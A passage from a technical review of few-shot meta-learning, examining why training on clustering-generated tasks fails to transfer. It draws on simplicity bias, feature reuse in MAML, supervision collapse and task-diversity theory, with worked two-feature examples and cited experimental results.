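Most reconstruction methods for photographs now hide part of the image and train the network to fill it in. The best known is the masked autoencoder (MAE). Balestriero and LeCun found that masking improves alignment on datasets such as CIFAR-100, though the best size for the hidden patches varies between datasets. They also proved that in the linear case, adding Gaussian noise to the input, an older way of making reconstruction harder, does not help classification. ACAI receives the whole image it has to rebuild, so neither masking nor anything else in its training pushes it to learn what belongs where in an image.

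*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares reconstruction with joint embedding, which trains a network to give two altered copies of an image similar embeddings while keeping the embeddings of different images apart. Its exact formulas for the linear case can be applied to the example above, with an embedding of 200 numbers, unlimited data and random changes to the background as the only alteration. A reconstruction method would drop the background to keep the last object pixel only if those changes had a standard deviation more than 83 times that of the background's natural variation. For joint embedding, any change to the background would be enough. When the irrelevant features are weak, the advantage reverses, and reconstruction needs less carefully chosen alterations than joint embedding does.

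They also tested deep networks on ImageNet photographs with increasing amounts of pixelation, noise and blur. MAE's accuracy fell by 25.1% on average from the mildest to the most severe corruption, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, which are both joint-embedding methods. This fits the theory, although blur and noise are only stand-ins for distracting backgrounds.

The best evidence against a general bias comes from *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Its model, Pixio, still predicts pixels, but hides larger blocks, because a network can fill a small gap by copying from its surroundings. Pixio also has a stronger decoder, so the encoder does less to reconstruct fine detail, and it uses several summary embeddings per image instead of one.

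They measured how often an image's ImageNet class can be predicted from its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. This test is relevant here because, like k-means, it depends on distances between embeddings. With the same two billion training images, the changes raised accuracy from 37.9% for the original MAE to 59.5%. Pixio reached 77.2% when it was trained on ImageNet's own photographs, without labels. A model that predicts pixels can therefore arrange photographs largely by subject.

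Pixio also matched or beat DINOv3, a leading joint-embedding model, on most tests of depth estimation, 3D reconstruction and the labelling of image regions. Details of colour, texture and position can help with these tasks even when they don't help name objects. Pixio did worse than DINOv3 when a linear classifier was used to name ImageNet objects from the embeddings. Part of that gap may come from the training data, since DINOv3's included many repeated ImageNet images and Pixio's was deliberately built without them.

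*A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) still describes the bias as typical, stating that methods which predict missing pixels or patches usually learn less abstract features than joint-embedding methods. A popular alternative is to predict the embedding of the hidden region instead of its pixels, but this does not guarantee useful features. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, trained such models on 100 ImageNet classes and varied only the shape of the hidden regions. Accuracy was 64.3% with blocks but about 40% with strips or scattered patches, which the network could fill in from simple local patterns. When the target was pixels, the shape changed accuracy by only 7 points.

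## Why does skill at such tasks not carry over to other tasks?

When clusters group photographs by background rather than by object, training reduces the meta-learner's sensitivity to objects, because that sensitivity acts as noise in the task. This happens even though the meta-learner receives the photographs themselves and could learn to recognise objects while it practises sorting backgrounds. A prototypical network with two features is simple enough to work through by hand.

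### A model with two features

Suppose every image has a colour c and a shape s. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The network's embedding of an image is

f(x) = (a c, b s)

where a and b set how much each feature counts. Training can change only these two numbers. The generated tasks are 2-way 1-shot and separate colours, so class 1 has c = +1, class 2 has c = −1, and both contain both shapes.

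Take a query image from class 1 with shape s, and call the shapes of the two support images s₁ and s₂. With one example per class, each support image is its class's prototype. The squared distance from the query to the correct prototype is b²(s − s₁)², because the colours agree. The squared distance to the wrong prototype is 4a² + b²(s − s₂)². The gap between the two, called the logit margin, determines how confident the network is in the correct class:

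m = 4a² + b²T, where T = (s − s₂)² − (s − s₁)²

T is +4 when the query shares its shape only with the correct support image, and −4 when it shares its shape only with the wrong one. Each case happens a quarter of the time, so shape helps as often as it hurts. The other half of the time, the two support images have the same shape and T is 0.

The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), a convex function, which means that losing some margin costs more than gaining the same amount saves. With a = b = 1 the margin is 8, 4 or 0, and the expected loss is

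¼ × 0.0003 + ½ × 0.018 + ¼ × 0.693 = 0.182

With b = 0 the margin is always 4 and the loss is 0.018. Because T averages zero and the loss is convex, any weight on shape raises the expected loss, whatever the value of a. With a held at 1, training therefore pushes b towards zero.

| b (with a = 1) | Expected loss on colour tasks | Accuracy on colour tasks | Accuracy on shape tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
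| 1 | 0.182 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 100% | 75% |
| 0 | 0.018 | 100% | 50% |

At b = 1, a quarter of the colour queries have a margin of zero. The network gets half of these ties right, so its accuracy is 87.5%. On shape tasks a and b swap roles, so the margin is 4b² + ka², where k is +4, 0 or −4. At b = 0, a quarter of the shape answers are right, a quarter are wrong and half are ties, so accuracy is 50%, the same as chance. Training therefore raises accuracy by 12.5 points on the colour tasks it can measure and lowers it by 37.5 points on shape tasks.

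The 75% accuracy in the middle rows depends on the embeddings having no noise. Without noise, even a tiny b determines the answer when colour favours neither class. Real embeddings also vary with lighting, position and other factors, and once that variation exceeds the shape signal, accuracy falls towards 50%.

### What the model leaves out

Training may stop before b gets near zero. The slope of the loss with respect to b is 1.0 at b = 1, but only 0.04 at b = 0.5 and 0.0003 at b = 0.1, so the remaining shape information disappears very slowly. If a can grow too, b falls even less. Starting from a = b = 1, gradient descent has lowered b only to about 0.58 by the time a has doubled. The loss is then below 0.000001 and training has almost stopped. Shape now contributes about a twelfth as much as colour to squared distances, so it has little effect on them, but the network still encodes it.

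A real network also has to learn to detect shapes. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, found that simple networks first use correlations between pairs of pixels and only later use edges and more complex structure. If colour alone brings the loss close to zero, training may never reach the later stage. That would fit how quickly the meta-learner mastered the ACAI clusters, though Hsu and colleagues did not examine its features.

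The model also assumes that colour and shape are independent, but in photographs, ships tend to appear with blue water. If shape agrees with colour in 75% of images, T averages +1 instead of 0, and with a = 1 the loss is lowest at b ≈ 0.33. An object feature that correlates with the background should therefore be weakened but not lost. Experiments on deep networks suggest that correlation preserves such features less well than the model predicts.

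### Suppressed features in deep networks

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, ran an experiment close to the two-feature model. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name one of these features while the other two varied independently. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to predict the unused features from the network's activations. The classifier did worse than it had with an untrained network but better than chance, so training had suppressed the unused features without removing them completely.

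In a second experiment, one feature determined the label and another was correlated with it. Training suppressed the correlated feature about as much as before until the two features agreed in 90% of images. At that point, the correlated feature became slightly easier to predict than in an untrained network. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the trained networks represented colour much better. In some layers of AlexNet, shape was even harder to predict than before training. The networks relied most on whichever feature was easiest to read from an untrained network, which was colour.

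Researchers call this tendency to use the simplest available feature "simplicity bias". In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined handwritten digits to photographs so that every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy, and randomly replacing the photographs barely changed their outputs. Yet one of these architectures reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

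They also proved a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer. In their setting, two of the inputs each predict the label perfectly, but one separates the classes with a single cut and the other needs two. After training, the weights on the simpler input are larger by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs. The weights on the other input barely move from their random starting values. In a related experiment, the networks used a simple feature that allowed 95% accuracy and ignored complex ones that allowed 100%.

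Learning the simple feature may leave too little gradient for the network to learn much else. Once that feature explains most of the labels, the remaining errors are small, and so are the weight changes they produce. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes this effect in networks trained on textures, which relied on a few coarse patterns even though fine detail predicted the labels better.

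The bias may be less absolute than Shah and colleagues found. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses their digit-and-photograph dataset and treats the top-ranked components of a network's spectrum as the network's most important features. It reports that this approach can find networks that use the photograph. However, the photographs in that dataset predict the label, while the object in a task made from colour clusters may not, so there is even less pressure to learn it.

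### Supervision collapse

The same loss of information occurs with human labels. In *CrossTransformers*, Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman (2020) call it supervision collapse. A network loses whatever its training tasks do not require, including information that new tasks will need. They trained prototypical networks on 712 ImageNet classes. On held-out classes the networks scored 46.4%, where chance is roughly 5%. An ordinary classifier trained on those held-out classes scored 84.2% on a similar test. Some of that gap reflects the classifier's extra labels, so Doersch et al. also examined the embeddings directly.

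Of 1,000 images from held-out classes, only 34.1% had an image from the correct class among their nine nearest neighbours, although 130 such images were available. More than half, 55.3%, had at least two neighbours from the same wrong training class. In one case, an image of a screw had images of buckeyes, which are tree nuts, among its nearest neighbours.

An earlier network had returned almost random neighbours, even for training images. It had been trained only on tasks that each contained similar classes, such as different insects. Doersch and colleagues point out that the network could give a beetle and a Beetle car the same embedding without affecting the loss, because no task contained both.

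To test whether the training tasks caused the poor transfer, the researchers changed half of them so that every image was its own class and the network had to match altered copies of it. The share of images with a correct neighbour rose to 48.8%, and the share with two or more neighbours from the same wrong class fell to 43.3%. Accuracy on Omniglot, which is very unlike the training photographs, rose from 49.87% to 68.50%. Altering the images without changing the classes lowered accuracy on almost every dataset, so the improvement came from the new tasks.

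This also suggests why practice on human labels partly transferred while practice on the ACAI clusters did not. Separating 712 kinds of object takes many different features, some of which are useful for new classes, but separating clusters that differ mainly in background colour and pose takes very few.

### What MAML carries over

A prototypical network keeps its embedding fixed on a new task, but MAML's inner loop can change every weight. A poor starting point might therefore matter less for MAML, if adaptation does change the features.

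Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, found that MAML's convolutional layers hardly change when it adapts to a new task. They trained MAML as usual on miniImageNet, then froze all four convolutional layers at test time so that only the final layer (the head) could adapt. Accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.3% on 5-way 1-shot tasks and from 63.1% to 61.0% on 5-shot tasks. They also compared the activations before and after adaptation on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity was above 0.9 in the convolutional layers and below 0.5 in the head, and this pattern was already present a third of the way through training.

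"Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?" concluded that MAML works mainly by reusing features already present in its starting point, rather than by rapidly learning new ones. ANIL, a simplified method that adapts only the head (the final layer), did about as well as MAML. So did a version that discards the head at test time and compares embeddings directly, which scored 48.0% on five-way MiniImageNet tasks with one example per class and 62.2% with five. On these tasks, MAML therefore transfers much the same kind of features as a prototypical network. If those features encode only background colour, a new head can classify images only by background colour.

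Training can make features worse than random ones, as one control experiment shows. Untrained convolutional layers gave 32.9% accuracy on the 1-shot tasks, while layers trained on all the tasks at once, with no adaptation to each task, gave 26.5%. The class numbers change from task to task, so without adaptation the network had no consistent labels to learn from.

*MAML and ANIL Provably Learn Representations* (2022) explains theoretically how the features form. The outer loop computes its gradient after the head has adapted, so each task improves the features in the direction that its own head uses. The features improve in every relevant direction only if the adapted heads are diverse across tasks, so training on thousands of colour tasks would keep improving the same few directions.

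Later researchers have questioned how general feature reuse is. Raghu and colleagues worked mainly with standard benchmarks, where training and test classes come from the same dataset. Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021), in *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?*, built artificial regression tasks that differed mostly in their early layers. On a scale from 0 to 1, MAML changed its representation by about 0.36 on one set of these tasks, compared with 0.10 on miniImageNet. So MAML can learn to change its features when the training tasks require it. Tasks made from colour clusters don't require it, because one set of colour features works for every task.

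*BOIL* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) changed the algorithm instead, freezing the head in the inner loop so that adaptation has to change the features. The table gives accuracy on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks after one inner gradient step.

| Training images | MAML | ANIL (adapts only the head) | BOIL (adapts everything else) |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 61.75% | 63.04% | 66.45% |
| Photographs of cars | 30.64% | 35.38% | 44.51% |

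When trained only on cars, BOIL, which changes the features during adaptation, scored almost 14 points higher than MAML. This is strong evidence that reusing features is not enough for transfer, but BOIL still scored 22 points lower than when it was trained on miniImageNet. *Understanding Transfer Learning and Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Techniques* (2023) replaced MAML's learned head with a random one before adaptation and showed that the learned head, not just the convolutional layers, plays an important part in the inner loop.

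### Can a few gradient steps recover a suppressed feature?

The two-feature model may explain why ordinary MAML has difficulty. Suppose shape affects the output through the product w b s, where b is the strength of the feature and w is the head's weight on it. The gradient for w is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to w. If both w and b are zero, both gradients are zero, so further training steps cannot restore the feature.

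If w and b both start at 0.1, recovery is possible but slow. With the inner step size of 0.05 that Hsu and colleagues used, 50 steps on a logistic loss raise the product of w and b from 0.01 to about 0.11. Colour, which starts with a feature strength of 1 and a head weight of zero, reaches 0.12 in five steps. The support set can also be misleading. In a 2-way 1-shot shape task, the two support images differ in colour half the time, and colour then appears to predict the label perfectly.

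A deep network has many routes from image to output, so it is unlikely to be stuck at exactly zero. But more inner steps alone may not help much. Miranda and colleagues increased them from 1 to 32 and found little change in representation or performance, even on tasks designed to require new features.

### What survives training on random labels

Some of what a network learns may be useful whatever the labels are. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a VGG16 network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with entirely random labels, then on 25,000 other images with real labels. In one setup, it learned the real labels faster than a network starting from scratch, even after they rescaled the weights to rule out the size of the weights as the explanation.

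The explanation lies mostly in the early layers. Maennel and colleagues proved that when a network trains on random labels with normally distributed inputs, the first layer's weights come to vary along the same principal components as the data. They observed approximately the same alignment on real images. They also reproduced the benefit without training on random labels by setting the initial weights of a small network's three convolutional layers from image statistics. Test accuracy after 100 training steps was 40%, compared with 31% without this initialization, but the advantage had shrunk to three percentage points after 1,000 steps.

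With a different initial scale and number of random classes, the same VGG16 design learned the real labels more slowly after training on random labels than it did from scratch. Its later layers had specialised in the random labels, and many of their units stopped responding when the task changed. This loss of capacity can hide the gain from the early layers. Making small networks wider reduced the problem, presumably because enough working units remained.

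The two experiments measured different things, so these results need not contradict the harm that random partitions did to MAML on Omniglot. Maennel and colleagues mostly measured how fast a network learned from thousands of images, and in both of their VGG16 examples final test accuracy on real labels was lower than with training from scratch. Hsu and colleagues measured accuracy after adaptation to a handful of images, which can be poor even when a network's early layers are sound.

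Maennel and colleagues found the alignment with real labels too, so it probably also occurs with colour clusters. If so, the meta-learner in the ACAI experiment may have had useful early layers beneath later ones specialised in background and pose. Resetting the later layers before downstream training would test this.

### When do more examples or longer training help?

For a prototypical network, more examples help by averaging out the irrelevant feature. In the two-feature model, suppose a shape task has K support images per class. Their colours increasingly cancel in the prototypes as K grows, while their shapes do not. Accuracy reaches about 84% when

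K ≈ ½ (a/b)⁴

That takes 8 examples per class when b is half of a, and about 5,000 when b is a tenth of a. A classifier that can give shape more weight would need far fewer, as long as both colours appear in each class. If b is exactly zero, only retraining the embedding can help.

Unlike prototypical networks, MAML can change such weights, which may be one reason it makes better use of extra data. After training on DeepCluster clusters, MAML gained 5.8 points of accuracy on miniImageNet when the number of examples per class rose from 20 to 50, while prototypical networks gained 2.0. Another reason, according to Hsu and colleagues, is that prototypical networks work best with the number of examples per class they were trained on, which was one.

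Hsu and colleagues also conjecture that a weaker prior matters less when the downstream task supplies more evidence. On 5-way Omniglot tasks, MAML trained on ACAI clusters was 25.6 points behind MAML trained on human labels with one example per class, and 11.1 points behind with five. The gap narrowed partly because the score with human labels was already close to 100%. On miniImageNet, the gap for DeepCluster clusters shrank only from 6.9 points with one example to 5.9 with 50. Extra examples did not help the network trained on random partitions, so they help only if the starting point can still learn from them.

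Fine-tuning helps most when training has discarded distinctions that the new task needs. Doersch and colleagues compared prototypical networks with a baseline that fine-tunes a network on each task, using support sets of 50 to 500 images. On types of aircraft, fine-tuning scored 68.69% and prototypical networks 53.10%. On traffic signs, the scores were 66.79% and 47.12%. Fine-tuning did worse on bird species, scoring 57.31% against 68.79%. ImageNet puts all commercial aircraft in a single class, so training on it gives no practice in telling them apart. Its training classes do, however, include 20 kinds of bird.

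How much data a network needs before it turns to a more complex feature may depend on a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) compares learning to compressing the labels into a rule and a list correcting its errors, with the aim of minimizing their combined length. Suppose a shortcut predicts 90% of the labels, so the corrections take 0.47 bits per label. A complex feature that predicts every label but takes 500 more bits to describe gives a shorter total after about 1,070 examples. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks changed features in the order this theory predicts.

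By the same reasoning, learning about objects can become worthwhile with more downstream examples, but not with more practice on colour clusters. Colour already predicts the practice labels, so a rule that also describes objects would be longer without correcting any errors.

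## When does success on training tasks guarantee success on downstream tasks?

Guarantees usually assume that training and downstream tasks come from the same distribution, but tasks made from clusters do not satisfy this assumption. The best-developed alternative is task diversity, which requires the training tasks together to depend on every feature that the downstream tasks need. Tasks made from colour clusters do not meet this requirement either.

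### Sampling error and mismatch

For a meta-learner with parameters θ, let L_gen(θ) be the expected query loss on a new generated task, and L_down(θ) the expected query loss on a downstream task. Training computes neither of these. It computes L_obs(θ), the average loss on the T generated tasks it has used. The gap between the loss that training measures and the loss that matters to users has two parts:

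L_down(θ) − L_obs(θ) = [L_gen(θ) − L_obs(θ)] + [L_down(θ) − L_gen(θ)]

The first bracket is the sampling error caused by training on finitely many tasks, and the second is the mismatch caused by drawing those tasks from the wrong distribution.

More tasks reduce the sampling error. For a fixed θ and a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of query images the system misclassifies, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error over T tasks by √(ln 40 / (2T)) with 95% probability. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves this bound. For the 480,000 tasks that Hsu and colleagues used on photographs, the bound is about 0.002.

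In practice, training chooses θ to fit those same tasks, so θ is not fixed in advance. *Transformers as Algorithms* (Li, Ildiz et al., 2023) proves a bound that allows for this choice. The bound grows with the variety of learning procedures the model can represent, but still shrinks as 1/√T when new tasks come from the training distribution. Generated tasks also reuse the same images, which adds a sampling error that only more images can reduce.

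The mismatch does not depend on T. In the two-feature model, a network that ignores shape has an expected loss of 0.018 on colour tasks and 1.36 on shape tasks, so the mismatch is 1.34 even after infinitely many colour tasks. The mismatch can also be negative. For example, Hsu and colleagues found lower accuracy on some generated tasks than on downstream ones.

One way to bound the loss on a new task, as Li and colleagues note, is to add the training loss to a suitable distance between that task and the training tasks. But a general-purpose distance makes the bound too loose here. K-means and people almost never divide images in the same way, so the distance between their tasks is close to its maximum and the bound permits any loss. MAML nevertheless learned useful features from DeepCluster's clusters. A useful guarantee should depend only on the differences between tasks that affect what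 the network learns.

### The task-diversity theorem

*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) assumes that all tasks share a representation h\*, a function that turns each input into r numbers. Task j has its own function fⱼ\*, and its labels depend on the input x only through fⱼ\*(h\*(x)). For photographs, h\* might return colour and shape, and fⱼ\* might use only one of them. The theorem also assumes that inputs have the same distribution in every task, and that the learner's model can express h\* and every fⱼ\*.

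The learner works in two stages:

1. It takes n labelled examples from each of t training tasks, and finds the representation ĥ and the t task functions that together give the lowest loss.
2. It freezes ĥ and fits only a new task function to m examples of the new task.

This is closer to ANIL, which adapts only the head, than to MAML. Tripuraneni and colleagues leave fine-tuning of the representation to future work.

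The definition of diversity compares two costs of using some other representation h′ in place of h\*. The average training cost is

d̄(h′) = (1/t) Σⱼ min over f of E[ ℓ(f(h′(x)), y) − ℓ(fⱼ\*(h\*(x)), y) ]

Here ℓ is the loss on one example, and the minimum means that each task may refit its own function f to h′. The worst-case cost d(h′) is the same expected difference for a single new task, whichever task in a set F₀ makes it largest. F₀ contains the tasks to which the learner should transfer. The training tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if every representation h′ that the learner could choose satisfies

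d(h′) ≤ d̄(h′)/ν + ε

Diversity rules out representations that do well on the training tasks but badly on new ones. For example, if ν is 0.1 and ε is 0, a representation that adds 0.01 to the average training loss adds at most 0.1 to the loss on any new task in F₀.

Given (ν, ε)-diverse tasks, the theorem states that with high probability the loss on the new task exceeds the best possible loss by at most about

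(1/ν) √( (C(H) + t C(F)) / (n t) ) + √( C(F) / m ) + ε

where C(H) and C(F) measure the complexity of the representations and task functions available to the learner. This version omits constants and logarithmic factors. The term with 1/ν comes from errors in the learned representation, and the term with m comes from fitting the new task's function.

Part of the representation error does not shrink as the number of tasks grows. The fraction under the first root equals C(H)/(nt) + C(F)/n. Only the first term falls as t grows; the second stays fixed because every extra task adds another function to fit. Even an unlimited number of diverse tasks with few examples each would therefore not bring this particular bound to zero.

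With enough training data and a reasonable ν, transfer can still help a lot. A learner starting from scratch must learn both the representation and the task function from the same m examples. For a classifier with d inputs and r relevant features, its error scales as √(d/m), compared with √(r/m) after successful transfer. With 1,000 inputs and two relevant features, transfer reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 500.

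### Diversity when tasks use colour or shape

If the task functions are linear, each task has a vector αⱼ of r weights and predicts αⱼᵀh\*(x). Tripuraneni and colleagues stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix A and define

ν̃ = σᵣ(AᵀA/t)

which is the smallest eigenvalue of C = (1/t) Σⱼ αⱼαⱼᵀ. In one sentence they write σᵣ(A) instead, but the theorem's assumption and the proofs use AᵀA/t. If ν̃ is above zero, the task vectors span all r dimensions, so every feature matters to some task.

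For squared loss, the proof is short. Let Λ be the covariance of whatever part of h\*(x) remains unpredictable from h′(x) by a linear function. Using h′ then costs a task with vector α exactly αᵀΛα. The average over the training tasks is tr(ΛC), and the worst case among new tasks with vectors of length at most 1 is λ_max(Λ), the largest eigenvalue of Λ. Since

tr(ΛC) ≥ λ_min(C) tr(Λ) ≥ λ_min(C) λ_max(Λ)

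the worst-case cost is at most the average training cost divided by λ_min(C), the smallest eigenvalue of C. The tasks are therefore (ν̃, 0)-diverse.

Now let h\*(x) = (c, s), with colour c and shape s each +1 or −1, independently. A colour task has the vector (1, 0) or (−1, 0), depending on how the program numbers the classes, and a shape task has (0, 1) or (0, −1). If every training task is a colour task, the vectors average to zero and their covariance is

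C = diag(1, 0)

The smallest eigenvalue is 0, so 1/ν is infinite. A representation that records only colour adds no error on the training tasks but adds 1 to the squared error on a shape task, which is as bad as always predicting zero. The definition then holds only when ε is at least 1, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. Training on more colour tasks doesn't help, because the matrix C is the same after one colour task as after 480,000.

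If a share p of the tasks depends on shape, C becomes diag(1 − p, p), and its smallest eigenvalue is p when p is below one half. Because of the 1/ν in the bound, keeping the representation error constant takes 1/ν² times as many examples per task, which gives the last column of the table.

| Share of shape tasks (p) | 1/ν | Training cost of ignoring shape | Cost on a shape task | Examples per training task, relative to p = 50% |
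|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 25 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 2,500 |
| 0% | infinite | 0 | 1 | no number is enough |

In this example, the inequality in the definition holds with equality. Ignoring shape raises the loss by p in training and by 1 on a shape task, which equals p/ν. A few shape tasks are enough to make the guarantee meaningful, but a rare feature has so little effect on the average training loss that the learner needs far more data to get it right.

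The theorem fits few-shot image tasks only loosely, because each task contains images from a few clusters and the input distribution therefore varies between tasks. The assumption of a shared representation is easier to meet, because h\* can include every feature that any task uses. But the training tasks must also cover each feature added to h\*.

### What would prove that transfer fails?

Training can still help with downstream tasks when the theorem's upper bound on the loss is infinite. Suppose that every training task depends equally on colour and shape, with the vector (1, 1)/√2. The smallest eigenvalue of C is again 0, because all the vectors lie along one line, and the network only needs to learn the sum c + s. The best linear prediction of s from this sum has a squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 with no information about s, so training on these tasks helps with shape tasks.

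Proving failure requires a lower bound, which shows that the loss must stay above some level. Tripuraneni and colleagues give the intuition for such a bound. If no training task uses some component of h\*, the learner cannot distinguish that component from a false one using the training data, and training does not help on a new task that needs it.

A small example turns this into a proof. Suppose each input consists of d independent, normally distributed numbers with variance 1. The first number is colour. Shape is a weighted sum of the others, with weights u of total length 1, and every direction of u is equally likely. The labels of colour tasks are the same whatever u is, so no number of colour tasks gives any information about it. The learner then gets m noiseless examples of a shape task, with m below d − 1. Even the best possible predictor has an expected squared error of

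1 − m/(d − 1)

With 1,001 inputs and 50 examples, that is 0.95. No learning procedure can do better on average, however long it has practised on colour.

This proof assumes that the unlabelled inputs contain no information about u and that the learner has no built-in bias toward the right answer. Neither assumption holds for real images. Photographs have plenty of structure apart from their labels, and convolutional networks are biased toward some features before any training, which is why the untrained layers that Raghu and colleagues tested scored above chance.

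The example shows only that practice on colour does not help. Proving that it does harm would require analysing the training algorithm to show that it removes useful features the network had at the start. The two-feature model provides such a proof for a network with just two adjustable numbers.

### Transformers that learn from examples in their input

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can learn a task without changing its weights. In this process, called in-context learning, it receives labelled examples as part of its input and predicts the label of a new item. Li and colleagues treat such a transformer as an algorithm that turns a list of examples into a predictor, much as F(S; θ) turns a support set into a classifier.

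Their definition of diversity has no separate representation and task function, so it compares whole algorithms. A new task is (ν, ε)-diverse over T training tasks if every pair of algorithms a and a′ that the model can represent satisfies

L_new(a) − L_new(a′) ≤ (1/ν) × (1/T) Σₜ [Lₜ(a) − Lₜ(a′)] + ε

where Lₜ is the expected loss on training task t. It follows that the trained model's excess loss on the new task is at most R/ν + 2ε. Here R is its excess loss on the training tasks, compared with the best algorithm for them.

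This condition is hard to meet. One algorithm might always sort by colour, while another uses the examples to work out whether colour or shape matters. Both are perfect on colour tasks, so the sum on the right is zero, but their losses on a shape task differ widely. The inequality can hold only if ε is at least as large as that difference. Li and colleagues leave checking the condition for real tasks to future work.

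One experiment tested whether distance from the training tasks predicts transfer, using a transformer with the GPT-2 architecture trained on 20 linear regression tasks. Each task had five inputs and a weight vector of length 1. The supply of training examples from each task was unlimited, so none of the error came from having too few. On new tasks, error increased with the distance between the task's weight vector and the nearest training vector.

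The linear theory alone would not predict this. If the 20 vectors pointed in random directions, they almost certainly spanned all five dimensions, so the smallest eigenvalue was above zero. Ordinary least squares would also have solved every new task, near or far, given enough examples. But when the set of training tasks is small and fixed, an algorithm can beat least squares by identifying which task the examples come from. In related experiments with 5, 10 and 20 inputs, the transformers did outperform least squares on their training tasks. Training tasks that span the right dimensions therefore don't guarantee success on new tasks when the model can specialise in individual training tasks, though it tends to specialise less as the number of tasks grows.

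### Does measured diversity predict transfer?

Chan, Pereida and Bergstra (2023), in *A Statistical Guarantee for Representation Transfer in Multitask Imitation Learning*, extend the diversity theorem to agents that learn by copying demonstrations, and test it in four simulated environments. Pretraining on other tasks generally helped more as the number of tasks and demonstrations grew. In the two harder environments, which involve running and walking, pretrained agents outperformed agents trained only on the new task, given the same number of demonstrations of that task. However, the experiments varied the amount of training data but not its diversity, and the researchers note that the field still needs a practical way to measure diversity before training.

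Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse of Low Task Diversity*, proposed one such measure, the diversity coefficient. It uses Task2Vec, a method that describes each task by a vector:

1. Take a fixed network, called the probe, and fit its last layer to the task.
2. For each weight in the rest of the network, compute the average squared gradient of the log-probability of a label, with labels drawn from the network's own predictions. This is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, and it shows how strongly the task depends on each weight.
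3. Compute the cosine distance between the vectors of two tasks, and average it over many pairs.

With 500 tasks per dataset and four probes, the coefficient ranged from 0.062 to 0.117 for miniImageNet and from 0.064 to 0.103 for CIFAR-FS, another collection of small photographs. Miranda and colleagues call these values low because they are close to 0 on a scale that runs to 1. Two probes had random weights and gave results similar to those of the trained probes, so the coefficient may depend little on whether the probe can recognise objects.

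They used the coefficient to study when MAML differs from a simpler method, which trains an ordinary classifier on all the training classes and then fits a new last layer to each task. On 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, MAML scored 62.4% and the simpler method 60.1%, a difference within the margin of error. On artificial tasks, the simpler method began to outperform MAML as diversity increased. These experiments compare two ways of training on the same tasks, so they do not show whether training on more diverse tasks improves transfer.

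An average distance can also miss the problem with uninformative clusters. The table adds a third feature, pose, to the linear example and applies the coefficient's averaging to the task vectors, ignoring their signs.

| Training tasks | Average distance between tasks | Smallest eigenvalue (ν̃) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% colour, 50% pose | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80% colour, 10% pose, 10% shape | 0.34 | 0.1 |

The tasks that never involve shape are the more diverse set when measured by the average, but the less diverse set when measured by the eigenvalue, which depends on the feature that the tasks cover least. Clusters that reflect background colour and pose, like those in the ACAI experiment, could therefore have a high diversity coefficient and still give no practice with objects.

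In *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning*, Kumar, Deleu and Bengio (2022) varied the diversity of training tasks directly by comparing eight ways of choosing their classes. They used six meta-learners, including MAML and prototypical networks, and four datasets. They represented each class by an embedding and measured diversity by the volume the embeddings span, scaled so that uniform random choice scores 1. Two of the eight ways of choosing classes favoured sets of dissimilar classes and scored above 12 on Omniglot. Four others repeated tasks or used only one task per update, and scored about 0.

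Higher diversity did not significantly improve accuracy overall, and one of the two methods with diversity scores above 12 often lowered it. Drawing a single batch of tasks and reusing it throughout training, with fresh images each time, worked about as well as choosing tasks uniformly. Repeating one task within each batch also did about as well as uniform choice, while using one task per update did worse, even though both methods had diversity scores of about 0.

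*Towards Task Sampler Learning for Meta-Learning* (2023) compares ten methods and also covers regression and transfer between datasets. More diversity did not significantly improve performance in this comparison either, and less diversity sometimes helped.

These results count against the rule that more varied tasks are better, but they do not contradict the theorem. All the methods Kumar and colleagues studied drew on the same human-labelled classes and differed only in how often each combination appeared. Even the reused batch could cover most of a dataset's classes. At the batch size of 32 they used for prototypical networks, random 5-way tasks would include about 59 of miniImageNet's 64 training classes. If the training tasks already cover the necessary features, the theorem is little reason to expect extra variety to help. Choosing dissimilar classes may even make a task less useful,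 since a network can tell a dog from a lorry without learning any fine detail.

Changing what the tasks require has had clearer effects. For example, Doersch and colleagues used image-matching tasks for half of their training, which is like raising p from 0 to one half in the linear example. The attribute experiments of Ren and colleagues also link transfer to what the training tasks cover. Neither group estimated ν, so their results support the idea that coverage matters but do not test how fast transfer should improve as ν rises.

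## How can this failure be told from overfitting and detected early?

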